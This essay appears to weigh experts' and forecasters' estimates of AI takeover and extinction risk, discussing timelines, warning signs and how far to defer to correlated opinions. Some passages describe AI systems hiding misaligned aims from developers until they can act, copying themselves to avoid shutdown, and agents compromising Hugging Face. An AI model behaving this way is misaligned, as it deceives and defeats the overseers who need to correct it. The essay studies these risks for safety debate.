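Soares puts the chance that humans are gone within ten years at more than 50 percent. If his estimate is only just above 50 percent, he and Shlegeris differ by about 0.9 bits on whether AI takes over in the next decade, assuming Soares expects any takeover to kill everyone. They differ by about 3.4 bits on extinction. Most of their disagreement about extinction would then be about how AI systems treat people after taking over.

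Hubinger's figure is close to the 9 percent that Shlegeris's answers imply, but the agreement may be accidental because Hubinger gave only a minimum. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and gave the figure on X during the uproar over a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. According to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he had also said that "the risk from present models is low" and that he worried about superintelligence, which could arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

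Shah now heads safety and alignment work on general AI at Google DeepMind. Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, summarises his view as "catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely". This summary fits Shah's estimates from 2020 and 2021, which ranged from about 3 to 9 percent, but it would also fit an estimate of 20 percent.

### Whether the gap is about time

Some of the disagreement disappears when the question covers a longer period and more kinds of disaster. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant saw a 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12 percent, a gap of 7.7 bits. When asked about the next thousand years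 and a wider range of disasters, including a steep fall in human well-being, the groups gave 40 and 30 percent, a gap of 0.6 bits.

Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the world changes as slowly as the sceptics expect, people will have centuries to notice and correct mistakes, whereas MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to leave very little time for that.

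### Trial and error

Shah thinks, as he did in 2020, that developers can test safety methods on weaker systems first. He now applies this to methods for supervising systems that know more than their developers, and for working out what those systems are thinking. He sees some danger that a method will stop working just when AI becomes able to take over. Christiano thought companies might even fix enough of the problem just by trying to sell a good product.

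Rodriguez put the optimistic case to Kokotajlo using a recent incident in which AI agents compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She suggested that OpenAI would learn from the incident, and asked why developers couldn't keep learning this way. Kokotajlo answered that a clever AI with the wrong aims may realise its developers would object to them, and hide them until it no longer needs to. Incidents teach developers only about the failures an AI can't or doesn't hide. He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and any of these changes could undo earlier fixes.

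This is MIRI's argument about having only one real attempt, but Kokotajlo draws a less bleak conclusion from it. He thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone to solve alignment. Given the same decade, he finds it plausible that a huge number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability could solve it in a few years. He and MIRI therefore disagree largely about whether anyone can get trustworthy AI researchers before solving alignment.

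Both sides expect good results on current models, so such results are weak evidence about hidden failures. A more informative test would be whether auditors can reliably find bad aims that someone has deliberately trained into a model and told it to conceal. Success would favour Shah, though MIRI could still object that a more capable system would hide its aims better. The participants in the 2023 project looked hard for evidence of this kind. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

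### Warning signs

Soares doubted in 2021 that AI would cause a disaster big enough to alarm governments but too small to kill everyone. Most forecasters on the 2026 panel expect at least a moderate AI disaster by 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by then, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Some panellists argued that such events would lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

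Governments have already acted faster than a pessimist might have guessed. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order came after the models were released, so it would not have counted toward the forecast. In the 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention after GPT-4's release.

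The pessimistic reply is that these are the wrong measures, because blocking a release, or access from abroad, doesn't stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one, which is the process Hubinger worries about. Kokotajlo thinks that companies won't slow down unilaterally, because their rivals would carry on. Hamamoto reports that he can imagine them pausing only if they had evidence that their own AI was plotting against them. An AI that hides its aims well would conceal that evidence, so anyone who accepts his argument about hidden failures has less reason to count on warnings.

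Someone who expects warnings may still doubt that people will heed them in time. If there is an 80 percent chance of a clear warning and a 50 percent chance that governments then stop the dangerous work, the risk falls a good deal, but there is still a 60 percent chance that nobody stops it. Both probabilities are guesses about politics, in which neither MIRI nor most alignment researchers have special expertise.

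### How far to defer

Both sides in the 2023 project could summarise each other's arguments accurately, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, but neither group moved much toward the other. Lack of study therefore probably doesn't explain every disagreement with MIRI, although Field's survey suggests that many AI experts haven't studied the question.

The best argument for deferring to other researchers is that if the case for a 95 percent risk were nearly conclusive, it should have persuaded more of the able people who spend their careers on it. Most of the summit's attendees, and former colleagues such as Shlegeris and Hubinger, take the danger very seriously and still give much lower figures. A MIRI researcher who can't find the mistake in their reasoning has some reason to suspect one in her own. Deferring can also raise an estimate. Aird notes that Shah gave his original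 5 percent before taking other people's views into account, and that he seems to have raised it to about 9 percent later in 2020 because of pessimism about sudden jumps in AI capability.

A MIRI researcher can argue against deferring to other people's estimates on the grounds that counting opinions is useful only when the people counted have a record of being right about similar questions, and nobody has one for superintelligence. Publishing papers on machine learning is evidence of skill at building AI. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, usually in a world that changes slowly, and the sceptics in the 2023 project explicitly relied on slow change. The worried participants started instead from a comparison with what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. If superintelligence is more like that, a good record of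 forecasting elections and wars may be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast its effects.

This is a reason to give outsiders less weight, but it does not justify giving MIRI's judgment more, since neither has a track record. A person who finds no reliable experts on either side has only the arguments to go on, and careful readers of those arguments have so far reached estimates from well under 1 percent to over 95 percent.

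### Agreement among colleagues

People sometimes cite how many of MIRI's staff are very worried as a reason to believe them. How much their agreement adds to the evidence depends on how they reached it. Suppose five researchers start from even odds, and each makes an independent observation that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. Combining their observations raises the odds to 32 to 1, or 97 percent. If all five instead read the same essay, and it is as strong as one of those observations, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, however many people read it.

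Most real groups are somewhere in between. If *n* people are equally reliable and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For five colleagues with a correlation ρ of 0.8, the result is about 1.2. Adding more colleagues barely raises it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

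Nobody has measured the correlation at MIRI, but it is probably high. Yudkowsky developed many of the arguments himself, his writing drew people to the field, and staff who discuss the problem every day tend to share each other's mistakes and insights. People who already find the arguments convincing are also more likely to apply and be hired. To the extent that this selection explains why five employees are worried, their agreement is evidence about whom MIRI recruits, not about the risk.

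MIRI researchers agree less than they are reputed to, however. The five MIRI answers in 2021 ranged from 66 to 98 percent, and Shlegeris said 50 percent while he worked there, so the staff evidently didn't all copy a number from Yudkowsky. This spread makes simple conformity less likely, but people can apply the same flawed argument with different degrees of confidence.

Estimates by MIRI's critics should also be discounted for lack of independence. Aird warned in 2020 that the estimates in his database were "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the people had seen each other's figures or talked at length. One commenter on the summit survey complained that the organisers had partly selected guests for sharing a cluster of views, and had given them memos by prominent people in that cluster before polling them. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30 percent of thinking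 on the subject. An organiser accepted that the guests were selected but thought the memos had less influence, since many people had probably answered before reading them. If the correlation among the 59 respondents was 0.5, their average was about as informative as the average of two independent estimates.

Estimates from people who formed their views elsewhere are more useful for this purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent. Both were well known in machine learning long before they warned about extinction, but they have since encountered many of the same arguments as MIRI's researchers, so they aren't fully independent either. Their agreement that the danger is real is probably stronger evidence than another MIRI employee's would be, but it supports a risk of about one in six. The case for raising that to 95 percent still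 rests mainly on reasoning that MIRI's researchers share.
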